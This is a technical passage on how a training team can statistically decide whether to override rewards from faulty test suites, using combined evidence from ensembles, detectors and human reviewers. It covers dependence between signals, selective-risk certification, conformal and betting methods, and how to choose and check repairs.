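A reward machine is an easier case than a written objective because the method can determine with certainty whether the agent reached its goal, while a training team can't be certain what a designer wanted. The threshold also applies to average error over many episodes, so a team could use it to decide when to review an objective, but not whether to change the reward for one program. The warm-up period and the comparison with the old machine are easier to adopt. A team could wait for a minimum number of audited cases after each repair and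 keep the existing test suite unless the replacement does better on cases with known answers.

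## Combining the evidence into one decision

When an ensemble, a detector and human reviewers all dispute the same reward, the team needs one probability to compare with its threshold. If the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

Suppose a program in the coding run passes its test suite, and an audit of similar tasks found that 10% of rewarded programs are wrong. Three signals suggest that this program is wrong, with likelihood ratios of 3, 6 and 8.

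| Evidence | Ratio | Natural log | Running log odds | Probability that the reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Ensemble | 3 | +1.10 | −1.10 | 25% |
| Detector | 6 | +1.79 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Reviewers | 8 | +2.08 | 2.77 | 94% |

The result is well above the 75% needed to change a reward, given the harms assumed earlier for wrong decisions. At a base rate of 1%, the same evidence gives a probability of only 59%, so the reward stays unchanged.

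The sum must also include signals that did not flag a problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a formula with a term for every judge, whichever way it voted. If the detector flags 60% of wrong programs and 10% of correct ones, the absence of a flag has a ratio of 40 ÷ 90, or 0.44. Without a flag, the probability in the example would be 54%, but leaving the detector out of the sum would give 73%.

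### When the signals overlap

Adding the logs assumes that the signals are independent among wrong programs and also among correct ones. The signals can still agree often overall, because they all respond to wrong programs. The assumption fails when they make the same mistakes. For example, the ensemble, the detector and the reviewers might all flag a correct program because its style is unusual.

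To measure the overlap, the team can run all three signals on programs with known verdicts and calculate each ratio again, using only the programs that the earlier signals disputed. The results might look like this:

| Signal | Wrong programs disputed | Correct programs disputed | Ratio alone | Ratio after earlier objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Detector | 60% | 10% | 6 | 75% ÷ 30% = 2.5 |
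| Reviewers | 80% | 10% | 8 | 80% ÷ 50% = 1.6 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives the correct combined ratio, however much the signals overlap. Here that ratio is 12, not 144. The log of 12 is half the log of 144, so only half of the log evidence is new. The probability falls from 94% to 57%, which is too low to change the reward. About two-thirds of the log evidence would have to be new for the probability to reach 75%.

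The difference comes mostly from shared false alarms. Independent signals would all dispute 2 of every 1,000 correct programs, but these dispute 30.

Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a more extreme example with three judges, two of which tend to vote together. For one combination of votes, a calculation that assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability to a label whose true probability is 3.8%, even though it uses each judge's exact error rates, though that combination occurs in less than 0.5% of cases. In tests with six real language models as judges, adding terms for pairs of judges gave higher accuracy than weighted voting: 90% versus 82% on relevance, 79% versus 72% on toxicity and 68% versus 61% on summaries.

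Different kinds of signals may share fewer errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between leading models and small ones that anyone can download. All of these judges read the same text, though, so the result is only weak evidence of how much errors overlap between a model, a test and a person.

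A team that has never measured its signals together can average their likelihood ratios. In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) study measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. Likelihood ratios qualify, and the hypothesis here is that the reward is right. Vovk and Wang prove that an average of such measures keeps this property however the measures depend on each other. Multiplying the ratios is safe only if the signals are independent or each ratio remains valid given the earlier ones.

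The average of 3, 6 and 8 is 5.67, and at most 18% of correct programs can have an average that high. Their product, 144, would imply a limit of 0.7%, which is too low because all three signals dispute 3% of correct programs in the example. The team can use the average to limit false alarms, but not to calculate a posterior, because it is not a likelihood ratio.

### Fixed rules, fitted models and staged review

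The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as overriding when two of the three signals support it. The rule is easy to explain and needs only enough labeled cases to check how often it is right. But it ignores the base rate and gives weak and strong signals equal weight. Even if the signals in the example were independent, the rule's overrides would be correct 64% of the time at a base rate of 10% and 14% of the time at 1%. At the 10% base rate, they would be correct 73% of the time when only the detector and reviewers supported overriding, but 31% of the time when only the ensemble and detector did.

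The best rule also depends on how the signals fail. Hossain and colleagues found that errors shared by most judges and errors concentrated in a small group call for different voting rules, so they used 100 labeled cases to choose among four rules. On all eight outside datasets of factual claims, the result was a simple majority, so a team that runs this check may end up with the simplest rule anyway.

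Logistic regression can learn how much to discount each signal. It fits a starting value and a weight for each signal:

log posterior odds = a + b₁ × (log ratio 1) + b₂ × (log ratio 2) + b₃ × (log ratio 3)

A weight of 0.5 halves a signal's log evidence. Weighting signals this way is standard in forensic science. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) used the method to combine measures of writing style with language model scores and judge whether two blog posts had the same author. The combined system gave stronger evidence when it was right and weaker evidence when it was wrong.

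The main difficulty is getting labeled data. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for this kind of fusion, requires users to supply a database of cases with known answers. A common rule of thumb is to have ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight, so fitting three weights takes about 30 wrong programs. Finding them by random sampling would take about 300 reviews if 10% of programs are wrong, and about 3,000 if 1% are.

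The team can save time by including more wrong programs, but the model then learns the wrong base rate. A model fitted to 500 wrong and 500 correct programs would give the worked case a probability of 92% instead of 57%. To correct this, the team divides the model's odds by the odds in the sample, then multiplies by the odds from its audit. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) likewise takes the prior odds from the numbers of each kind of case in its training data. The correction works only if the labeled programs are typical of the wrong and correct programs in the run.

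Fusion may also add very little. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) combined several confidence scores for language-model outputs and then tried to certify a limit on the error rate. Kotte proves that the statistical guarantee holds if separate data are used to fit the combination and to certify the limit. In the experiments, the chance that the combined score ranked a reliable output above an unreliable one rose by only 0.4 percentage points on average across 34 configurations. In the worst case, it fell by 15.4 points because the model overfitted a small sample. Fusion certified no configurations beyond those that a single score had already certified.

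Those scores all measured a model's confidence in its own output, so each may have added little to the others. Running a program or asking its designer could add more. Even so, before relying on a fitted model, a team should compare it with the best single signal.

A staged process saves the evidence that takes the most effort to gather for cases where it could change the decision. In the worked case, the ensemble and detector together give a 45% probability that the program is wrong. That exceeds the 20% needed to leave the program out of the update. An objection from the reviewers would raise the probability to 57%, still short of the 75% needed to change the reward. Reviewers at this stage approve 20% of wrong programs and 50% of correct ones, so their approval would lower the probability only to 25%. The decision is the same either way, so the team could have skipped the review. At a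 base rate of 5%, the first two signals give 28%, and approval would lower it to 14%. The review could then change the decision, because the team keeps the score when the probability is below 20%.

This process needs error rates for each stage, measured on the cases that reach that stage. The reviewers' ratio is 8 on all programs but only 1.6 on the harder ones that are already in dispute because of the other signals.

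Some cases will need closer review however well the team ranks them. If a share μ of proposed overrides would be wrong, and the team tolerates a share α of wrong overrides among those it makes, Kotte shows that it must hold back at least (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) of the proposed overrides. Among programs that all three signals flag, 43% of overrides would be wrong. To reduce the error rate to 25%, the team would have to hold back at least 24% of these cases.

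The process can also fail if nobody rechecks the cases that the initial screening stage cleared. The ensemble misses 40% of wrong programs, and later reviewers would never see them. Zhang screened each problem by sampling 16 programs before training, but programs written during training exposed conflicts on 74 problems where the screen had found none. The team should therefore review a random sample of cleared cases, and some cases that it considered overriding but did not.

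### Pooling cases that share a defect

A single defect can affect many tasks. If hundreds of test suites come from one buggy template, evidence about any of them helps show that the template is broken. Zhang notes that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors do not average out over training as random ones would. This repetition also makes a shared defect easier to prove.

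Suppose 1% of templates are broken. An ensemble disputes results from 60% of the suites built on a broken template and 20% of those built on a sound one. One dispute has a ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the template is broken only to 3%. If the team checks 20 suites from the template and the ensemble disputes 12, each dispute multiplies the odds by 3 and each of the other eight suites multiplies them by 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5:

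3¹² × 0.5⁸ ≈ 2,076

The probability is now 95%. With only eight disputes, the ratio would be 1.6 and the probability would stay below 2%, so the team must count the suites that the ensemble did not dispute.

This calculation assumes that the ensemble's errors are independent from suite to suite. If the ensemble misreads the template's format, that one error could explain all 12 disputes. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 suites provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. As a rough correction, scaling down the log evidence in proportion brings the probability back to about 3%. Zhang describes a similar ambiguity. When every training run fails a problem's extra tests, the tests may be broken, or the runs may all share one wrong convention. Someone therefore has to read the template and reproduce the bug.

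Ignoring such overlap makes pooled evidence look far more precise than it is. Zhang's 2,821 conflicts gave an estimate of the share of genuine errors only about as precise as 66 independent conflicts would have given. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect when they pooled judges' votes. In the worst-affected category, counting each vote separately produced a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when they counted each comparison once.

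If a team defines the class too broadly, it can withdraw sound suites along with faulty ones. Suppose a contractor wrote 1,000 suites for another run. Of these, 900 use a template that makes 95% of them faulty, and 100 use a different template with a fault rate of 5%. In a random sample of 100 suites, the team would find about 86 faulty, which gives a lower bound of 79% on the fault rate. If the team treated all the contractor's work as one class, it would meet a 75% threshold and withdraw everything, including 95 sound suites from the second template.

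A class of cases can be too wide even within one problem. On Zhang's balanced-expression problem, blaming the disputed empty-input test for all 81 conflicts would excuse 21 programs that failed other tests. But a very narrow class may contain too few cases. If a team checks three suites and finds faults in all of them, the lower bound on the fault rate is only 37%.

It is safest to define a class of suites by something that could cause the fault, such as a shared template or reference solution. The team should define the class before seeing which suites the signals flag, then check some members that no signal flagged. Even strong evidence that a template is faulty justifies only repairing the template, not changing the reward of every program it graded.

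### The decision record

A short written record lets someone else check the calculation later. In Zhang's audit, a person signed each rule for excusing a conflict, and the analysis software was set to produce totals only with the signed file. A training team could likewise block an override until its record is complete.

In the worked case, suppose the team has already investigated 63 programs that all three signals disputed and found 36 of them wrong. That rate is 57%, the same as the corrected ratio gives, and its lower bound can be calculated without assuming that the signals are independent.

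| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The suite rewarded a program that gives wrong answers on inputs it does not test. The problem statement covers those inputs. |
| Base rate | 10% of rewarded programs on similar tasks, from a random audit of 1,000 (95% interval 8% to 12%) |
| Signals | Ensemble objected (3), detector flagged (6), reviewers objected (8); the team ran no other checks |
| Dependence correction | Combined ratio reduced from 144 to 12, using programs with known verdicts |
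| Posterior | 57%, with a lower bound of 46% |
| Decision | Leave the program out of the update, which requires 20%. Do not change its reward, which requires 75%. |
| Next step | Have a person work out the answers for new inputs and run the program on them. New evidence with a ratio of about 3.5, after allowing for overlap, would bring the lower bound to 75%. |

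## Guaranteeing a limit on wrong overrides

A decision record gives a probability for one program. A team also needs to know how often its rule is wrong across all the overrides it makes, because slightly overconfident probabilities can look reasonable in every record and still do harm. The share of these overrides that are wrong is called the selective risk. With enough labeled cases, a team can put an upper limit on it.

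### Choosing a threshold from labeled cases

The general method is selective prediction. A system scores each case, acts if the score is high enough and otherwise declines to act. Here the score is the probability that the reward is wrong, and declining means leaving the written reward alone. To find a threshold with an acceptable selective risk, the team can:

1. Choose the highest selective risk it will accept, α, and the chance it will accept of certifying a bad threshold, δ. In the examples below, α is 25% and δ is 5%.
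2. Run the complete override rule on a random sample of cases, called the calibration set, without changing any rewards.
3. Have people determine which of the proposed overrides would have been right.
4. Start with a strict threshold and calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of wrong overrides above it. If the bound is at most α, move to the next looser threshold.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the loosest threshold that passed.

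Kotte proves that a team can test many thresholds this way without correcting for multiple tests. The scan can certify a bad threshold only if the strictest bad threshold passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The first threshold can pass only if it accepts enough cases, so Kotte tests only thresholds that accept at least 20.

If the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, at most 5% of calibration sets would lead the team to certify a threshold whose true selective risk is above 25%. This limit applies to the average override above the threshold, not to any single one. A certified rule could be wrong almost every time on one unusual template, so the team still needs a threshold for each case. The certificate tests whether the probabilities behind that threshold are accurate enough.

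### How many labels a 25% limit needs

If the true selective risk were 25%, the chance of seeing n right overrides and no wrong ones would be 0.75ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.75) = 10.4

The team therefore needs 11 labeled overrides if none is wrong.

When some are wrong, a simple option is Hoeffding's bound, which applies to the average of any independent values between 0 and 1:

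upper bound = observed share wrong + √[ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

If 10% of the labeled overrides are wrong, the square root can be at most 15 percentage points, so n must be at least ln(20) ÷ (2 × 0.15²) = 66.6, or 67 overrides. If 20% are wrong, it can be at most 5 points, and the team needs 600 overrides, because the required number is proportional to the inverse square of that maximum.

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary when every override is either right or wrong. The exact binomial bound, called Clopper–Pearson, certifies the 25% limit when three of 30 overrides are wrong.

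Cases that qualify for an override may be rare. If one in 500 qualifies, finding 67 means searching about 33,500 cases, or 42% of one pass through the coding run. Labeling is less of a problem, since people need to judge only the 67. At 33 minutes each, the average for the SWE-bench Pro repairs, that takes about 37 hours.

These figures also assume that the overrides are independent. Eight programs written for the same task may provide only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If so, the team would need 320 programs from 40 tasks to match 67 independent overrides. Zhang's 2,821 audited conflicts provided only about as much information as 66 independent ones.

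### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a closely related method, but its usual form limits a different quantity. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, apply it to language models that choose the better of two responses. A wrong choice has a loss of 1, while a right choice or a refusal to choose has a loss of 0. With n labeled cases, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

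[n ÷ (n + 1)] × average loss + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. If the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, its expected loss is at most α.

Because refusals count as zero loss, the guarantee limits wrong choices as a share of all cases, not as a share of the choices made. That is almost useless for rare overrides. If one case in 500 qualifies for an override, wrong overrides can't exceed 0.2% of cases even if every override is wrong, so a 25% limit holds automatically.

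Cheng and colleagues also explain why a panel of judges needs joint calibration. If a team calibrates each judge separately and then takes a majority vote, the guarantee no longer applies, because the team did not calibrate the vote itself. An override rule that combines an ensemble, a detector and reviewers likewise has to be calibrated as a whole.

### Limiting disagreement with people

Two methods limit errors among the verdicts that a model judge actually gives, using human preferences as the correct answers.

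*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung and colleagues (2025), tests thresholds in sequence, as in the procedure above. It estimates confidence by having a model imitate several human annotators and measuring how much the imitated annotators agree. When one judge model's confidence is too low, the case goes to another. The guarantee limits how often accepted verdicts differ from human judgments.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach relies on disagreement falling as confidence rises, which becomes less true as the number of responses grows. When one large model judged summaries, agreement was lower at the higher confidence level in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with 20. Narrowing the candidates to a shortlist first largely fixed the problem. Kotte's proof suggests that a scan that stops at the first failure stays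 valid even without this relationship, but it may stop early and accept few cases. The problem is more likely to arise when a team chooses among several replacements for a reward than when it decides only whether the reward is wrong, since that decision has just two options.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the judge prefers whichever response comes first, the average is near 50%, so its verdict is less likely to pass the threshold. To set the threshold, the method adds α points for each right verdict in the calibration set that would pass and subtracts 1 − α for each wrong one. It uses the loosest threshold that gives a total of at least 1. For a 25% limit (α = 0.25), four right verdicts and no wrong ones are enough, compared with 11 in the earlier calculation.

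With a target disagreement rate of 10%, SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines, and its accepted verdicts disagreed with people 9.7% to 9.9% of the time. These rates are averages over 1,000 random splits of the data, and they are so close to the target that many individual splits probably exceeded it.

SCOPE also claims too much in its theorem that the average error among accepted verdicts stays within the limit whenever calibration and future cases are exchangeable. If a judge is wrong 40% of the time whatever its confidence, no threshold can reduce its error rate to 25%. Yet its four most confident verdicts would all be right in about 13% of calibration sets, and the method would then accept verdicts that are wrong 40% of the time. The sequential procedure can also certify a bad threshold by luck, but its guarantee limits the chance of this to 5%. SCOPE's benchmark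 results still stand, since its confidence scores did help to separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

A later paper, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), has a judge search the web and try again when it isn't confident about a factual answer. The judge declines to give a verdict only if it remains uncertain. With a 20% error limit, one judge accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions without searching. A training team could similarly run a disputed program on new inputs before declining to override its reward.

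The guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, one for each attempt, but the method searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most verdicts. A stricter variant divides δ by the number of pairs. With 100 candidates for each threshold, that correction would raise the smallest sample that can establish a 25% limit, assuming it contains no errors, from 11 to 43.

### How many overrides a team must decline

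The earlier formula for the share of proposed overrides that a team must hold back comes from counting the wrong ones. Let μ be the share of candidate overrides that would be wrong and p the share that the team makes. Wrong overrides that the team makes can be at most α × p of all candidates. Any other wrong candidates must be among those it declines, which are 1 − p of the total. Therefore

μ ≤ α × p + (1 − p)

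and rearranging gives

share declined = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

In Zhang's audit, 52.43% of the conflicts did not involve a genuinely wrong program. A team that considered overriding all 2,821 rewards and wanted a selective risk of at most 25% would have to decline to override at least 36.6% of them, or about 1,032.

Declining so few would require a score that ranks every right override above every wrong one. The team could then make all 1,342 right overrides plus the 447 wrong ones that the 25% limit permits, but it should decline the wrong ones too. The formula is therefore useful for checking whether a target is feasible, but a poor guide to how many overrides to make.

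In practice, certification often fails. Kotte tried to certify thresholds for 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 of them, and a method based on betting did so in 80, or 11%. Most of the failures to certify occurred on tasks where the models' overall error rate was well above the target. The certificates were reliable when they could be issued. Across five random divisions of the data, only one of the 409 thresholds certified by betting exceeded its error target on new cases.

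### Why training breaks the guarantee

The guarantees so far assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. But each training update changes the policy and therefore the programs it writes. Overrides add to this change because they alter what the policy learns.

Suppose a team certifies a limit of 25% on wrong overrides, using a threshold at which 10% are wrong, so the odds that an override is right are 9 to 1. If the rule's detector then weakens as much as the verifier did in the earlier recalibration example, the odds fall by a factor of four, to 2.25 to 1, and 31% of overrides are wrong, which exceeds the certified limit.

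Frequent recalibration helps only if the team can collect enough cases each time. To be 95% confident that five successive certificates all hold, the team could use 99% confidence for each. If 10% of overrides were wrong, Hoeffding's bound would then require 103 overrides per certificate, or 515 in all. But if one case in 500 qualifies for an override, a full pass through the coding run produces only 160 overrides. When overrides are this rare, the team should probably have a person check each one, which would take about 88 hours per pass at 33 minutes each.

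To test what happens when the data change, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, for example setting them on one collection of factual questions and applying them to a harder one. Fixed thresholds missed the 10% error target on 14 of 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each outcome, also missed it on 14 of 16, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried.

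The minimum share of declined cases explains much of this failure. Average error on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have required declining at least 33% to 82% of cases. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because the paper's formula, as printed, loosens the threshold after errors and tightens it after successes, which is backward. If the experiments used that formula, they did not fairly test the adaptive method. Kotte does report that adaptive thresholds did better when the data changed gradually, with violations in 1 of 25 settings, compared with 15 of 25 under fixed thresholds.

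Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes if it receives outcomes only for the cases it accepts. A team therefore needs labels for some of the overrides it declines. A monitor that had labels for every case and declined whatever it could not certify did not violate the limit on any of the same 16 transfers.

### Betting against a threshold

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, propose a method for deciding whether to release each answer a model gives while it is still learning. The method is meant to guarantee an error limit at every point in the stream of answers.

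An ordinary confidence bound isn't designed for continuous checking. A team that keeps waiting for 11 correct overrides in a row will eventually see them, however bad its threshold is. The team can solve this by placing a running bet that the threshold is safe, at odds that would be fair if exactly 25% of its overrides were wrong.

The bet starts with 1 unit of capital. For each override above the threshold, the team chooses a stake, b, before it learns the outcome. A right override multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.25b, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1 − 0.75b. With a stake of 2/3, a right override multiplies the capital by 7/6 and a wrong one halves it. If 25% of overrides are wrong, the expected multiplier is

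0.75 × 7/6 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 1

If more than 25% of overrides are wrong, the expected multiplier on capital is below 1. Capital can still grow by luck, but Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, provided it starts at 1, never becomes negative and has no expected growth. The team can therefore check after every override and certify the threshold with 95% confidence once capital reaches 20. With a stake of 2/3, this takes 20 right overrides in a row, or about 43 overrides if 10% are wrong.

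Khosravi and Huo run a separate bet for each of 15 thresholds and use the loosest threshold that passes. To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 5%, each bet would have to reach 300 instead of 20. That takes about 82 overrides if 10% are wrong and the stake is 2/3. The paper's formula sets smaller stakes, which would roughly double the number of overrides needed.

The guarantee has several conditions:

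- The policy, the score and the stake for each case must be fixed before anyone knows its outcome.
- Stricter thresholds must not have higher error rates than looser ones.
- A threshold that is safe must stay safe, or change slowly enough for scheduled restarts to deal with it. Each restart cancels all certificates, and earning new ones takes roughly 100 to 400 cases.
- The standard version needs outcomes for declined cases too. Labeling a random tenth of cases also works, but certification can take up to ten times as long.

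A training team can easily meet the first condition, but the third is much harder because the policy keeps changing. The method requires safe thresholds to remain safe, though future cases don't have to look like past ones. Even then, the theorem allows the observed error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks as the number of released answers grows.

The researchers tested the method in five training runs, one per task, using four language models. After every 100 questions, they fine-tuned the model on its correct answers.

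| Task | Target error | Final error among released answers | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 25% | 19.8% | 52.0% |
| Health licensing questions (HEAD-QA) | 30% | 27.2% | 90.9% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 15% | 10.1% | 64.7% |
| Legal case matching (CaseHOLD) | 35% | 28.5% | 59.7% |
| Competition math (MATH) | 40% | 32.2% | 53.3% |

On the first four tasks, standard conformal risk control also stayed within the target, but it released only 3% to 17% of answers. The new method releases far more answers and still meets the target at the end.

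The evidence that it works throughout training is weaker. The models generated 10,300 answers in total, and the researchers made each stream five times longer by replaying its answers in shuffled order, which removes much of the change over time that makes training difficult. The 20 repetitions for each task were reshuffles of the same answers, not separate training runs. On the math task, the running error rate reached 57.7% against a target of 40%. The paper does not count this as a violation because it adds the theorem's margin to the target.

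Khosravi and Huo also tested the method on 16 streams whose order they chose to make the task difficult. It never exceeded its limit, but on nine of the streams it released nothing. An override method that never acted would leave every specification error in place.

### Where the labels come from

Khosravi and Huo's guarantee limits how often a verifier rejects the released answers. They assume the verifier is deterministic and leave imperfect verifiers as an open problem. That assumption is reasonable for a math problem with a known answer, but in an override the verifier itself is in dispute.

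If a team used the disputed test suite to label its overrides, every override would count as wrong, because an override contradicts the suite by definition, and no threshold would pass. If the team used the panel of models that proposed the overrides, every override would count as right and every threshold would pass. Neither result would be evidence of what the designer wanted.

The same problem arises in Overman and Bayati's *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025). One model pursues the main goal, and a more cautious "guardian" (a person or another model) takes over when the first model doesn't score one option clearly above the rest. The method limits the average loss as measured by the guardian's own scores, so if the guardian misjudges what is safe, the method limits the wrong loss.

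The labels for overrides therefore have to come from outside the rule, for example from someone who reads the problem statement and the designer's notes without seeing the panel's verdict. These labelers also make mistakes. If they approve 20% of wrong overrides but never reject right ones, a true selective risk of 25% appears as 20%, and a true risk of 10% appears as 8%. The team would then have to certify a limit of 20% instead of 25%. Because the gap between the observed rate and the limit shrinks from 15 to 12 percentage points, Hoeffding's bound would require 105 labeled overrides instead of 67.

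Each label also has to cover the whole override, including whether the replacement is correct. In Scarinci and colleagues' study of product listings, the panel's replacements were wrong in 44.5% of disputes, but a team that checked only whether the original label was wrong would have measured a selective risk of 33.2%.

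## Choosing what replaces the overridden objective

A team that has proved a test suite wrong still has to decide what the policy should learn from instead, and the replacement needs its own evidence.

The three claims behind an override are also less likely to be true together than separately. Suppose the team is 90% sure that a suite is wrong. If it is wrong, the team is 90% sure what the designer intended, and if they are right about her intent, they are 90% sure that the repair serves it. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, just below the 75% assumed earlier for changing a reward. This estimate is slightly pessimistic, because a poor replacement for a faulty suite may do no more harm than the suite did.

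Ignoring a program or withdrawing a task requires only the first claim, because neither puts anything in the objective's place.

### What each remedy costs when it is mistaken

| Remedy | Cost of a mistake | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the program | One wasted program | Mostly, since the policy can write more programs for the task |
| Withdraw the task | Eight wasted programs per pass, and less practice at that kind of problem | Yes, by restoring the task |
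| Repair the test | Wrong scores on every pass for the programs that the new test misjudges | Only by returning to an earlier copy of the model |
| Substitute an inferred reward | Wrong scores wherever the inference fails, possibly on many tasks | Only by returning to an earlier copy of the model |
| Stop and ask the designer | Her time, and a delay | Yes, if the task stays out of training while she decides |

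Restoring an old test file does not remove what the policy learned from the new one. Zhang saved a copy of each model every 100 steps. On that schedule, a team that made a bad repair at step 150 and discovered it at step 350 would have to return to step 100 and repeat 250 steps of a 400-step run.

Withdrawing a task is easy to undo, but it can still require strong evidence. Under the earlier assumptions, ignoring a correctly scored program wastes 1 unit and ignoring a wrongly scored one saves 4. If the suite is sound, withdrawing the task wastes 8 units per pass. If the suite is faulty and misjudges four of the eight programs, withdrawal saves 16 units and wastes 4, a net gain of 12. The threshold is therefore 8 ÷ (8 + 12), or 40%. If the suite misjudges only two programs, the threshold rises to 80%. If it misjudges only one, withdrawal does more harm than good even when the suite is certainly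 faulty.

Withdrawals can also remove a whole type of problem from training. Xu and colleagues note that researchers often exclude math problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. They found that models trained on easily checked answers did poorly on these harder-to-check problems.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark's maintainers chose between repairing and withdrawing tasks. Two audits that relied on language models flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and engineers then spent about two hours on each. The maintainers repaired 68 of the flagged tasks, left 43 unchanged and removed 89.

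The engineers could add a missing requirement to a task's instructions, but they generally discarded the task if the fault was in its tests. In one task, the tests required the name "Sample", while agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". The engineers repaired the instructions by stating that the suffix should be removed. In another task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a cache that stored nothing would pass. The engineers discarded that task because they had decided not to write new tests.

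This rule suits a benchmark built from real software fixes, because the developers' fix is evidence of what they wanted. But if the problem statement is a training team's only record of intent, the team can't safely edit it to match the tests.

### How often repairs are defective

Rajan measured the 61.9% defect rate for model-written repair tests by running tests written by Claude Sonnet 4 on the developers' correct fixes. The tests were supposed to reject known bad patches, but 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Rajan examined six such failures from a related run and found a specific bug in each test, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that reversed the documented behavior.

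A repair test must also reject the bad patch. In the runs where Rajan had discarded tests that rejected the correct fix, a model judge often approved tests that didn't reject the bad patch. Of the 42 approvals Rajan could check by running the code, 16 were wrong. In a run where those tests hadn't been discarded, the judge reported that 7 of 8 faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

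Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier version of Rajan's paper, which reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired for $3.60, a count that relied on the judge. The revised paper confirms two repairs among the eight tasks that were actually faulty, although most of the new tests also targeted the wrong patches because of a file mix-up.

Model-written repairs can still be useful if a team runs them before adopting them. In a later audit of training data, Rajan required each test to accept the correct fix and reject the bad patch, and obtained such a test for 290 of 324 bad patches. The 61.9% defect rate therefore applies to unfiltered drafts. But filtering them requires a correct reference solution. The reference for Zhang's capital-letters problem had a bug, so a test based on it could have passed both checks and still been wrong.

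A test that blocks one bad patch may still miss another. After the SWE-bench Pro repair, Rajan attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found bad patches that passed the tests on 23. The maintainers had checked each of the engineers' repairs by asking a second engineer to solve the task from the edited instructions, without having seen the original task or the developers' fix. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it can't reveal tests that accept bad work.

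*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for repairing websites that a language model had generated to train web agents. Many of the sites had broken links or tasks that no sequence of actions could complete. The system looked for defects, repaired the most important ones first and repeated the process until it could find a way to complete every task. The researchers then checked a sample with a separately written search program and by replaying tasks themselves. The rate of tasks wrongly marked feasible was 12.4% without repair and 2.3% with it.

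This figure measures the errors left after several rounds of repair, so it is not comparable with Rajan's 61.9%. A closer comparison comes from a set of defects that the researchers labeled by hand, where 90.8% of repairs removed the defect without creating another critical one. When a single language model did the checking, the figure was 74.3%. With simple rule-based checks, the share of feasible tasks rose from 48.6% to 53.2%, but people's success rate on the tasks fell from 36.9% to 27.2%.

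Website defects are also easier to repair because many of them are contradictions within the site. In one example, a shop listed a mouse at $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another, and the system set every page to the database price of $24.99. Making the site consistent was enough because the shop was generated and nobody had a true price in mind. If a designer had meant $34.99, the same repair would have spread the wrong price to every page.

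### What repair has gained in training

When Zhang replaced the original MBPP tests with the larger set, the model's pass rate on new problems was only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Correcting wrongful rejections of math answers had a larger effect. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46% in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The method uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects, which adds about 6% to the time per training step.

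The difference most likely arises because wrong rejections can remove everything the policy would have learned from a problem. Suppose one of eight answers to a hard problem is correct. That answer has an advantage of +2.65 if the checker accepts it, but if the checker rejects it, all eight answers score 0 and the policy learns nothing. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker found no correct answer on 50% of problems, compared with 35% for language model judges. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard problems, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary mix.

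When a test suite wrongly accepts a program, correct programs for the same task usually still earn reward. Zhang found that every passing program failed the extra tests in only 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests. The untrained model also tended to write the same kinds of wrong programs. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but apparently did little to change what the model could do.

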